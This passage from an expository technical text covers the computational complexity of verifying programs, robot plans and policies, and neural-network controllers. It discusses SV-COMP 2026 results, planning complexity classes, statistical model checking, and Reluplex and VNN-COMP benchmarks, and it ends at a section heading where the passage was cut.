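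SLAM also handled only sequential programs. It could check the alternation rule, which concerns the order of calls within one thread, but not whether the lock stops two processors from using the buffer at the same time, which is a question about concurrency. Shaz Qadeer and Dinghao Wu later used SLAM to analyse concurrent programs, but only for runs that switch between threads at most twice. SLAM could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines either.

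### The 2026 software verification competition

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) shows how far automatic tools have come since then. In 2026 it had 36,402 tasks for C programs, 3,049 more than the year before. Each task consists of a program, a property and the correct answer. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

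| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
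| Real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

A tool earns two points for a correct proof and one for correctly reporting a violation, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. Developers therefore have good reason to let a tool give no answer when the result is uncertain. The overall winner, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 tasks and gave only ten wrong answers. CPAchecker solved more tasks, 21,632, but came second because the overall score weights all categories equally. Both tools use counterexample-guided refinement among other techniques.

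UAutomizer left 19,852 tasks unsolved. In about 96 per cent of these it gave no usable answer, which can happen when a tool runs out of time or memory or cannot handle some feature of the program. In another 736 tasks its answer was correct, but none of the independent checking programs confirmed the evidence it supplied. In the reachability category, ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 correct answers to CPAchecker's 8,418, but finished second because 2,456 of its answers remained unconfirmed, compared with 365 of CPAchecker's.

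The scores in SV-COMP (2026) vary much more between individual groups of programs than between whole categories. The table gives the best score of any tool, including tools that no longer have active developers.

| Programs and property | Tasks | Best score | Maximum score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product lines (programs with optional features), reachability | 597 | 929 | 929 | 100% |
| Linux device drivers, reachability | 2,318 | 3,456 | 4,440 | 78% |
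| Programs with arrays, reachability | 427 | 478 | 741 | 65% |
| Hardware designs written as C programs, reachability | 1,224 | 450 | 1,951 | 23% |
| GNU core utilities, memory safety | 163 | 26 | 231 | 11% |
| Intel TDX module, reachability | 836 | 71 | 1,014 | 7% |

These are shares of points, so they cannot be compared directly with SDV's 97 per cent, which is the share of checks that gave a result. The Linux tasks also use different rules and drivers. Still, tools do much better on drivers than on most of the other realistic programs in the table. Hardware designs are difficult in this form even though they have finitely many states, which suggests that unbounded memory is often not the main obstacle.

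The Intel TDX module isolates virtual machines from the rest of a server. Its score may also be low because many of its tasks are new (the group had only 146 in 2025) and the organisers introduced a special function for them that fills a block of memory with arbitrary values. Beyer and Strejček plan to add more tasks with this function to encourage developers to support it.

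## A warehouse robot's plan: the cost of more steps and a richer model

SLAM checks existing drivers. An engineer can check a robot's plan in much the same way, but must first have a plan to check, and finding one is often harder than checking it. The difficulty of both tasks depends less on the number of steps than on what the model includes, such as uncertainty about where things are, actions that can go wrong, clocks, batteries and other robots.

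A *plan* here is a sequence of actions, a *policy* is a rule that chooses actions from what the robot observes, and the *horizon* is the number of steps considered. The input format matters as much as before. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) calls a model *flat* if it lists every state. *Compact* models, like the warehouse description with 206 local states, list only variables or components and the effects of actions.

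### One run or a billion

Suppose the robot has a list of 1,000 actions, knows where every parcel is and which doors are open, and each action has exactly one result. The plan then has a single run. A checker calculates the 35 bits of each state from the previous state and tests whether the robot is standing in a closed doorway. Checking a plan of a million actions takes a thousand times as long. The model's 2.56 billion states don't affect the time, because the checker calculates only the states that the run visits. A second robot with its own list of actions adds 7 bits to each state, but it multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 100.

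Suppose the warehouse has 30 doors and the robot has no record of which ones the night shift left open. The plan has to be safe for all 2³⁰ possible starting states, about 1.07 billion. A known starting state can also lead to 2³⁰ different runs if 30 of the actions each have two possible results, such as stopping at the intended position or one position short of it.

A single unsafe run is still easy to check given its starting state and the result of each action, so every unsafe plan has a short proof that it is unsafe. This puts the safety question in coNP. A small change to a construction by Littman and colleagues shows that the question is also coNP-complete. In their construction, an action gives n variables random values, checks which clauses of a Boolean formula are true, and sets another variable, *satisfied*, if all of them are. If *satisfied* marks the bad state, the plan that takes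 this action once is safe exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

That plan has only one step, so the difficulty comes entirely from the uncertain variables. Extra steps are a problem mainly for a checker that follows each run separately. With two possible results per action, a plan of 50 steps has up to 2⁵⁰ runs and a plan of 100 steps up to 2¹⁰⁰. A checker can instead keep the set of states the robot might be in after each step. That set never contains more than 2.56 billion states, and checking 100 steps takes at most about twice as long as checking 50. Doubling the number of components squares the limit, to about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ states.

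Leaving the order of the actions open also makes a plan harder to check. If k actions can happen in any order, the plan represents k! sequences. Littman and colleagues show that, for flat models, deciding whether all of these sequences succeed with a probability above a given threshold is coNP-complete, although checking any single sequence takes polynomial time.

### A policy that never finishes

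In *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, Saribatur and Eiter consider a robot searching for a missing person in a grid with obstacles. The robot can see only along its own row and column. Its policy is to go to the farthest reachable point in sight until it finds the person.

On a three-by-three grid, the robot starts in a corner, sees that its column is clear and its row is blocked, and drives to the far end of the column. In one arrangement of the obstacles, it finds the person from there. In another, which looks the same from the start, the farthest point it can see is the corner it came from, so it drives back and repeats the two trips forever. In a third, two points are equally far away, and the robot may choose the right one or go back.

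Saribatur and Eiter prove that deciding whether such a policy always reaches its goal is in PSPACE, and that it is PSPACE-hard for realistic choices of the modelling language. Littman and colleagues found the same complexity for plans with loops, even when there is only one action and it has exactly one result. In their proof, the action carries out one step of a Turing machine with limited memory, much as the small automata did earlier, and the plan repeats it until the machine accepts.

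A fixed sequence of actions is as long as its run, but a policy can be exponentially shorter than its run. "Repeat until done" takes one line and may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps on a machine with 100 bits of memory. Checking a deterministic plan therefore takes linear time if the plan is a list and is PSPACE-complete if it is a loop. A written-out time limit makes the problem easier, as in bounded model checking. Checking safety is then coNP-complete if the policy can quickly calculate its next action. A neural-network policy raises further problems.

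### Adding up probabilities

Many plans cannot be certain to succeed, and an engineer may want to know whether the probability of success is high enough. Littman and colleagues use the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is none. The plan "dig, dig, build" has a moat in three cases out of four when it starts to build, so it succeeds with probability

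3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

A plan that checks for a moat after each dig, stops once there is one, and digs at most three times succeeds with probability 0.46875. It does better with less work, averaging 1.75 digs.

The castle model has four states, but in a compact model with n uncertain variables, the sum may have 2ⁿ terms. Deciding whether the total exceeds a threshold is complete for the class PP (*probabilistic polynomial time*). A problem is in PP if some randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers "yes" with probability above 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. The standard PP-complete problem, MAJSAT, is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a Boolean formula true. The action that evaluates a formula turns this into a question about a plan, because using the action once makes *satisfied* true with probability above 1/2 exactly when more than half of all assignments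 satisfy the formula.

PP contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE. It is hard because the margin between a majority and a minority can be tiny. A formula with 35 variables has 34,359,738,368 assignments, and a single one can decide whether most of them satisfy the formula. A planner rarely needs an answer that exact. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems had similar properties to random NP problems, which gave them some hope that SAT-solving techniques would carry over to PP.

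### Plans longer than anyone can write

*Classical planning* is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a known start to a goal, when every action has only one possible result. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. (STRIPS is an early planning system whose way of describing actions became standard.) The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. One such action is "if the robot is at position 17 and door 2 is open, it leaves position 17 and arrives at position 18".

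The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how long a plan can be. It has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, all stacked on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the second. Moving n discs therefore takes two transfers of n − 1 discs and one move of the largest, or 2ⁿ − 1 moves in total.

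| Discs | States | Moves in the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 1,048,575 |
| 64 | about 3.4 × 10³⁰ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A compact description of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle grows only polynomially with the number of discs, but carrying out the plan for 64 discs at one move per second would take about 585 billion years. A checker can confirm a plan in time proportional to its length, but this plan is too long for anyone to write down.

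The puzzle is still easy. A solver can move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the remaining turns make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The right direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. This policy is short, and a proof by induction shows that it works for any n. So a long plan doesn't mean the problem is hard if the plan has a pattern. But some solvable planning problems, like some safe systems, probably have no short certificate of any kind, not even a policy with a proof.

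Bylander also found restrictions that make planning easier. If no action makes a condition false, each action is useful at most once, so a shortest plan is no longer than the number of conditions, and the problem is NP-complete. Planning takes polynomial time if every action changes only one condition and depends only on conditions being true. A slightly modified version of the *blocks world*, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, fits this second restriction. The planner can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. But this may waste moves, and Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest plan for blocks is NP-hard.

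He concluded that the results were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", which uses only the formal description of a task. Further knowledge of the task can help, as the blocks show. If a warehouse designer keeps an empty area for unstacking parcels, it is easy to find a plan, though not necessarily the shortest one.

### What the robot can see

If actions can have several results, the robot may need a *conditional plan* instead of a single sequence of actions. In a conditional plan, later actions depend on what the robot observes. The complexity of planning depends on how much the robot can observe. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) studies plans that must reach the goal with probability 1, given a compact model.

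With full observation, the robot always knows the current state. Finding a plan then resembles a game in which the robot chooses each action and the result is random. The plan must include a response to every possible result. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete.

A robot without sensors can still have a plan that works. For example, it might be anywhere in a corridor with ten positions. If it moves left nine times, and a move against the end wall has no effect, it must be at the left end. Each move shrinks the set of positions where it might be, from ten to nine and finally to one. The planner searches through such sets, called *belief states*, instead of single states. With n variables there are up to 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states.

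Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved in 2000 that finding a plan without observation is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Rintanen gives a more direct proof, based on a Turing machine whose tape has exponentially many cells. The planning problem cannot have a variable for every cell, so it has variables for just one, the *watched* cell, whose position the robot doesn't know. The plan has to specify what the machine does at each step, including the symbols it reads. If the plan is wrong about any cell, it fails from the starting state in which that cell is watched. The plan must work from every starting state, so it has to be right about the whole tape.

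With partial observation, the robot must track belief states and also react to what it sees. Rintanen proved that finding a plan is then 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes time of the form 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the input length and p is a polynomial. None of these three problems has a polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals PSPACE.

### A finite model with an undecidable question

The engineer next asks for a plan that reaches the goal with probability above, say, 0.9, instead of with certainty. If the robot has no sensors and there is no limit on the plan's length, no algorithm can decide for every model whether such a plan exists. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this using a connection to *probabilistic finite automata*.

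A probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states, reads a sequence of symbols and may flip a coin at each one. Its emptiness problem is to decide whether any sequence leads to an accepting state with probability above a threshold. If the symbols are actions and the accepting states are goals, the problem is to decide whether the robot has a plan that is likely enough to succeed. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) shows that this is undecidable even for a single automaton, whose number of states never changes. The undecidability therefore comes neither from unbounded memory, which Rice's theorem relied on, nor from state-space explosion.

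A longer plan may have a higher chance of success, and no general method can calculate a length beyond which there is nothing more to gain. A program could try all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on. It would find a good enough plan if one existed and otherwise run forever. As Rintanen explains, the problem is different when the plan must be certain to succeed, because the exact probabilities no longer matter. Instead of probabilities, which can take infinitely many values, the planner needs to track only which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of states.

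Sensors do not remove the problem unless they show the complete state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that planning without observations is a special case of planning with them, so planning with observations is undecidable too.

An engineer can avoid the problem by limiting the size of the plan. Littman and colleagues consider plans that may contain loops but are no larger than the model's description. There are finitely many of these, and an algorithm can check each one. Finding a plan of this size is NP-complete for a flat model and PSPACE-complete for a compact one. If the plan also has no loops, the complexity for a compact model drops to NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a method for PP. The size limit may rule out the best plan, but a robot with a fixed amount of memory could not follow an arbitrarily large plan.

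### Clocks and batteries

The warehouse model so far has steps but no durations. A realistic door might have to stay open for at least 5 seconds and close within 10. *Timed automata*, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s, describe such rules with clocks. All the clocks run at the same constant speed. A step can reset a clock to zero, and a rule can compare a clock's value with a whole number.

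A clock can have infinitely many values, but most of the differences between them don't matter. If no rule mentions a number above 10, a single clock has 22 cases to check: the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the ten intervals between them, and everything above 10. With several clocks, the checker must also track which one will reach its next whole number first. Alur and Dill grouped the clock values into finitely many *regions* and proved that deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can generate the regions one at a time, so adding clocks does not raise the complexity class.

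Clocks add to the number of states. For n clocks with largest constant c, Alur and Dill's upper bound is n! × 2ⁿ × (2c + 2)ⁿ regions. With five clocks and constants up to 10, that allows up to about 20 billion regions for each of the warehouse's 2.56 billion states. If the engineer measures time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the largest constant becomes 10,000 and the bound grows by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁴. Practical tools merge many regions, but the bound shows how quickly the number of states can grow with extra precision.

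A battery is harder to model than a clock, because its charge falls while the robot drives and rises while the robot is plugged in. *Hybrid automata* combine discrete steps with variables that change continuously at different rates. Their reachability problem is undecidable in general. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in the 1990s that it is undecidable even for automata with only clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause.

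Model checking hybrid automata is undecidable in general because an exact real number can hold unlimited information. A hybrid automaton can store a counter's value n as 2⁻ⁿ, halving it to add 1 and doubling it to subtract 1. Two counters without an upper limit are enough to imitate any Turing machine. Henzinger and colleagues also found a decidable case, in which the system resets a variable whenever its rate changes. That case doesn't cover the robot, because its battery keeps its charge when it leaves the charger.

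After 20 halvings, the stored number is below one millionth, and no battery meter could distinguish it from the next value. The undecidability therefore depends on a precision that real robots don't have. In 2012, Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed that, over a bounded time and a bounded number of switches, an algorithm can always either prove that a system is safe or report that a slightly disturbed version of it is unsafe. An engineer would usually want to know about the second case anyway. The calculation can still take a very long time.

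### Robots with their own aims

The checker can let other robots in the warehouse, perhaps belonging to another company, do anything the model allows, just as it lets a door open or close at any time. The policy then passes only if it is safe against all of these behaviours. This adds components to the model, but the problem remains PSPACE-complete. However, the check may reject a good policy because of something no sensible robot would do, such as blocking its own route to the charger.

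To exclude such behaviour, the engineer has to model the other robots' goals. A common assumption is that the robots are in a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no robot could do better by changing only its own policy. Michael Wooldridge and colleagues studied this under the name *rational verification*. If each agent has a goal in LTL, deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a given property is 2-EXPTIME-complete, because the checker must compute what each agent could achieve by deviating.

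Finding a policy against opponents is a game even if their aims are unknown. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart considers an environment whose reaction may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent must reach a goal state within b actions, whatever the environment does, and b counts towards the size of the input. This problem is PSPACE-complete, and Stewart's proof uses only three environment states and two actions. A problem with few states can therefore still be hard if the environment's reactions depend on the past. Deciding whether the agent can avoid bad states is complete for exponential space when runs are exponentially longer, and undecidable when their length is unlimited.

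Planning for a team of robots is hard if each sees something different, even when they share a goal. A single robot with partial observation needs a plan for its own belief states, but a robot in a team also has to consider what the others may have seen. For a flat model and a short horizon, finding a good enough plan is PSPACE-complete for one robot. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved around 2000 that it is NEXPTIME-complete for two. (NEXPTIME is defined like NP, but with exponential time instead of polynomial time.) *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) describes team problems in a logic that relates several runs of a probabilistic model. Checking formulas of this logic is undecidable, and the proof gives an undecidability result even for teams in which each agent fully observes its own local state.

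### The results by input format and horizon

In this table, "written out" means the length of the input is at least the number of steps, and "none" means the number of steps is unlimited.

| Task | Input format | Horizon | Complexity | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sequence: known start, one result per action | compact | written out | linear in the number of steps | simulation |
| Check that a sequence is safe: unknown start or several results | compact | written out | coNP-complete | from satisfiability, as above |
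| Check a plan with loops | compact | none | PSPACE-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Check whether a sequence's success probability exceeds a threshold | compact | written out | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| The same | flat | written out | polynomial time | Littman and colleagues |
| Check a timed automaton for reachable bad states | automaton with clocks | none | PSPACE-complete | Alur and Dill |
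| Check a hybrid automaton for reachable bad states | automaton with continuous variables | none | undecidable | Henzinger and colleagues |
| Check whether some equilibrium has an LTL property | compact, with an LTL goal for each agent | none | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Wooldridge and colleagues |
| Find a plan: known start, one result per action | compact | none | PSPACE-complete | Bylander |
| Find a plan that is certain to succeed, full observation | compact | none | EXPTIME-complete | Littman |
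| The same, no observation | compact | none | EXPSPACE-complete | Haslum and Jonsson |
| The same, partial observation | compact | none | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Rintanen |
| Find a small loop-free plan with success probability above a threshold | compact | written out | NP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Find any plan with success probability above a threshold, partial or no observation | flat or compact | none | undecidable | Madani, Hanks and Condon |
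| Find a strategy against an environment with memory | states listed, reactions given by a program | written out | PSPACE-complete | Stewart |
| Find a joint plan for two robots with separate observations | flat | written out | NEXPTIME-complete | Bernstein and colleagues |

### Estimating the risk by simulation

A plan's probability of success is often easy to estimate, even when it is very hard to calculate exactly. *Statistical model checking* runs the model many times with random outcomes and counts how often the plan succeeds. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons published an early version in 2002.

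Each run gives one bit of information, success or failure, however large the model is. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 implies that n independent runs estimate the true probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so about 18,400 runs are enough. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the warehouse with three robots, which has 25.6 trillion states, needs no more runs than the castle with four states.

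Rare failures take many more runs to rule out. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a probability of one in a million or more with 95 per cent confidence requires this chance to be at most 0.05 when p = 10⁻⁶, which takes about three million runs without a failure. The last column assumes 1,000 steps per run and a million steps per second.

| Aim, with 95 per cent confidence | Runs | Time |
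|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.01 | about 18,400 | 18 seconds |
| Estimate within 0.001 | about 1.8 million | 31 minutes |
| Rule out a failure rate of one in a million | about 3 million, all clean | 50 minutes |
| Rule out a failure rate of one in a billion | about 3 billion, all clean | 35 days |

Sampling does not contradict the PP-completeness result, because it can need too many runs when the true probability is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.900001, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion as the number of runs needed to tell them apart. A plan with loops may also take 2¹⁰⁰ steps to finish, which makes even one run too long to simulate. Some tools reduce the number of runs for rare failures by making the failures more likely in the simulation and correcting the result afterwards, but choosing which events to make more likely requires knowing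 roughly how the failure happens.

The method also needs a probability for every choice in the model. Suppose another company's robot makes 30 left-or-right choices, and exactly one combination leads to a collision. If the simulation chooses at random, about one run in a billion ends in a collision, so three million runs without one are very likely. But if the robot's actual route is the dangerous combination, it collides every time. No number of random runs gives a bound on the risk from a robot that does not choose at random. The engineer would have to sample separately for each of the robot's possible policies, and if the robot reacts to what it sees, the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

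## Neural-network controllers: checking a learned policy over time

A robot's policy may be a trained neural network. Research on checking such networks began with single decisions and still mostly concerns them, although a robot's safety depends on what happens over many decisions.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading and both speeds, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early version looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take less than three megabytes. An earlier method of certification simulated 1.5 million encounters, but a network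 can receive infinitely many inputs, so these tests cannot rule out a bad answer on an untested input.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could prove statements about these networks for every input in a given range. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in six layers. Earlier exact tools had handled networks with about 20 neurons. The table shows some of the properties the program checked.

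| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours | 76,020 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours | 58,914 |
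| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | | |

The violation was a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown.

### Three neurons and eight cases

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function applied in this last step is called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

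Suppose a warehouse robot measures the distance x to the obstacle ahead, up to 7 metres, and a network with three neurons sets its speed in metres per second:

a = ReLU(x − 1), b = ReLU(x − 3), c = ReLU(x − 6)

speed = a − b + c

The robot stands still within a metre of the obstacle, reaches 2 metres per second at 3 metres, and goes faster only beyond 6 metres. The property to check is that its speed is at most 2 metres per second whenever its distance x from the obstacle is at most 4 metres.

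A neuron is *active* if it outputs its sum and *inactive* if it outputs 0. Once a checker has fixed which neurons are active, the speed is a linear function of x, and a linear-programming solver can check the property quickly. Three neurons have eight combinations of active and inactive, while the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Bounds rule out many of these combinations. If x is between 0 and 4, then x − 6 is negative, so c is inactive. The output of a is between 0 and 3 and that of b is between 0 and 1, so the speed is somewhere between −1 and 3. This does not yet prove the property, so the checker splits the problem on b:

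| Case | a | b | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x between 0 and 3 | between 0 and 2 | 0 | at most 2 |
| x between 3 and 4 | x − 1 | x − 3 | exactly 2 |

In the second case the bounds also show that a is active, so two cases are enough instead of eight. The choice of neuron matters because, after splitting on a, the plain ranges would still leave b undecided for x between 1 and 4.

Newer tools bound each neuron with straight lines instead of ranges. For x between 0 and 4, a is at most 0.75x, and b is at least 0 and at least x − 3. These bounds give a maximum speed of 2.25 instead of 3, which leaves less to prove by splitting. The tool α,β-CROWN calculates such lines on a graphics processor and splits only where they are too loose.

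In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex often split on only about 10 per cent of the neurons before bounds settled the rest. The first property in the table took about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. On eight simple test properties with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

### A Boolean formula as a neural network

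Bounds cannot always avoid the splits, unless P equals NP. Katz and colleagues set out to prove that deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete, by translating Boolean formulas into networks. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause such as "p or q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of all n clauses. Its output can reach n exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

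A network's inputs can also be fractions, and the original proof fails to exclude them. It requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and a small number ε, but x = 0.5 gives a sum of 0, which meets the requirement. The condition x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0 does exclude fractions between 0 and 1, because in that range it holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in both halves of the original NP-completeness proof. One half must show that every violation has a short proof. A list of the active neurons is enough, since a linear program can then find an input that violates the property in polynomial time. Such an input is not enough by itself, because a real number may have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that the problem remains NP-hard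 with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Proving that *no* input violates the property is therefore coNP-complete. This is probably easier than the PSPACE-complete reachability problem for components, because a pass through a network has a fixed number of steps.

### From 300 neurons to millions

The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives tools a network, a property to check and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 of the 2,699 problems (95 per cent) in the main track. The table includes two benchmarks from outside that track, VGG-16 and the vision transformers.

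| Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct advice in a given region | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class for similar sentences | 1,080 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same class after small changes to the image | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | same | 200 | 87.5% |
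| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same, changing from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same | 200 | 62.5% |

Network size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every problem for the largest network but left more than a third unsettled for transformers almost 2,000 times smaller. The share settled also depends on which problems were included, since the organisers of several image benchmarks had removed the cases that a simple method could prove.

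In a 2023 account of David Dalrymple's plan for verifying AI systems inside a formal world model, Kolly and Segerie wrote that the best methods could verify a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. The first number is a little low, because the ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons. The second is plausible, because a 2022 benchmark includes VGG-16, which has about 13.5 million neurons, counting from its standard design.

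But these figures are for very different kinds of properties. An ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of the situations an aircraft might meet. An image property usually covers tiny changes to one picture. Most neurons stay active or stay inactive across all those changes, so the checker has few cases to split. In one robotics benchmark, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A million-neuron network that passes such a check may still misclassify a different picture.

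The ACAS Xu networks give a fairer measure of progress because they have stayed the same. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check the first property, counting only the networks it could handle. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Better hardware accounts for some of the difference, but the gain is still large.

The tools can give wrong answers. One benchmark in 2025 had 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported that the property held in 12 of them, and CORA did so in 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. Because of rounding, the same input can also violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

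Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues tightened the rules in response, as they describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if, in a fixed test environment, it violates the property exactly. The competition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, a tool that two researchers built in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code.

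### Half a second at a time

A proof that an ACAS Xu network always gives the required advice doesn't show that two aircraft will never collide. The advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. Checking this whole cycle is called *closed-loop* verification, while checking the network alone is called *open-loop* verification. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

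The small speed controller shows why the closed loop is harder. Suppose the robot sets its speed every half second, so from a distance of x metres from the obstacle, its next distance is x − speed/2. It starts between 2 and 3 metres away. In this range its speed is x − 1, so the next distance is (x + 1)/2. The robot keeps getting closer to the 1-metre mark but never crosses it.

A simple checker might calculate the ranges of possible distances and speeds separately. To find the smallest next distance, it would combine the smallest current distance with the highest speed, even though the robot never drives fastest when it is closest.

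| Time | Actual range of distances | Range from the simple checker |
|---|---|---|
| start | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 1 second | 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.125 to 1.25 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

After three decisions the checker reports a possible collision, although the robot is still more than a metre away. Each range contains every possible distance, so the method never misses a collision. But it starts each step from a range that is already too wide and widens it further.

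Practical tools track how the variables depend on each other. CORA, for example, uses *zonotopes*, which describe a set as a centre point plus fixed directions, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. If speed and distance depend on the same unknown number, the zonotope shows that they rise together, and in this example CORA computes the exact ranges.

The problem returns when a neuron could be either active or inactive, because the set of possible states then bends. The tool can enclose the bent set in a larger, simpler shape, which adds error, or split it into two pieces. If every step splits every piece in two, 50 decisions produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, pieces. A longer horizon can therefore increase both the accumulated error and the number of pieces.

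### A safe set that covers every horizon

An inductive invariant makes it unnecessary to follow the robot step by step. For the speed controller, "the distance is at least 1 metre" is such an invariant. Between 1 and 3 metres the next distance is (x + 1)/2, which is at least 1. Between 3 and 6 metres it is x − 1, which is at least 2. Between 6 and 7 metres it is x/2 + 2, which is at least 5. Checking a single decision is therefore enough to prove that the robot never hits the obstacle.

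For more complicated systems, a second neural network can learn to describe such a set. The competition's *cersyve* benchmark combines this network with the controller and the system's dynamics into one larger network, so an ordinary open-loop tool can check it. In 2025 the winner settled all 12 problems, proving that six of the candidate sets were valid and the other six were not.

Another benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. The winner settled all 80 problems. However, a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor represents its dynamics, and the proofs do not cover the difference between this network and the real aircraft.

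The cersyve networks are tiny, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and are for systems with two to six state variables. VGG-16, by comparison, has 150,528 inputs. The tools can handle VGG-16 because they check small neighbourhoods of single images, whereas an invariant has to hold throughout the relevant state space.

### Building only the states a policy reaches

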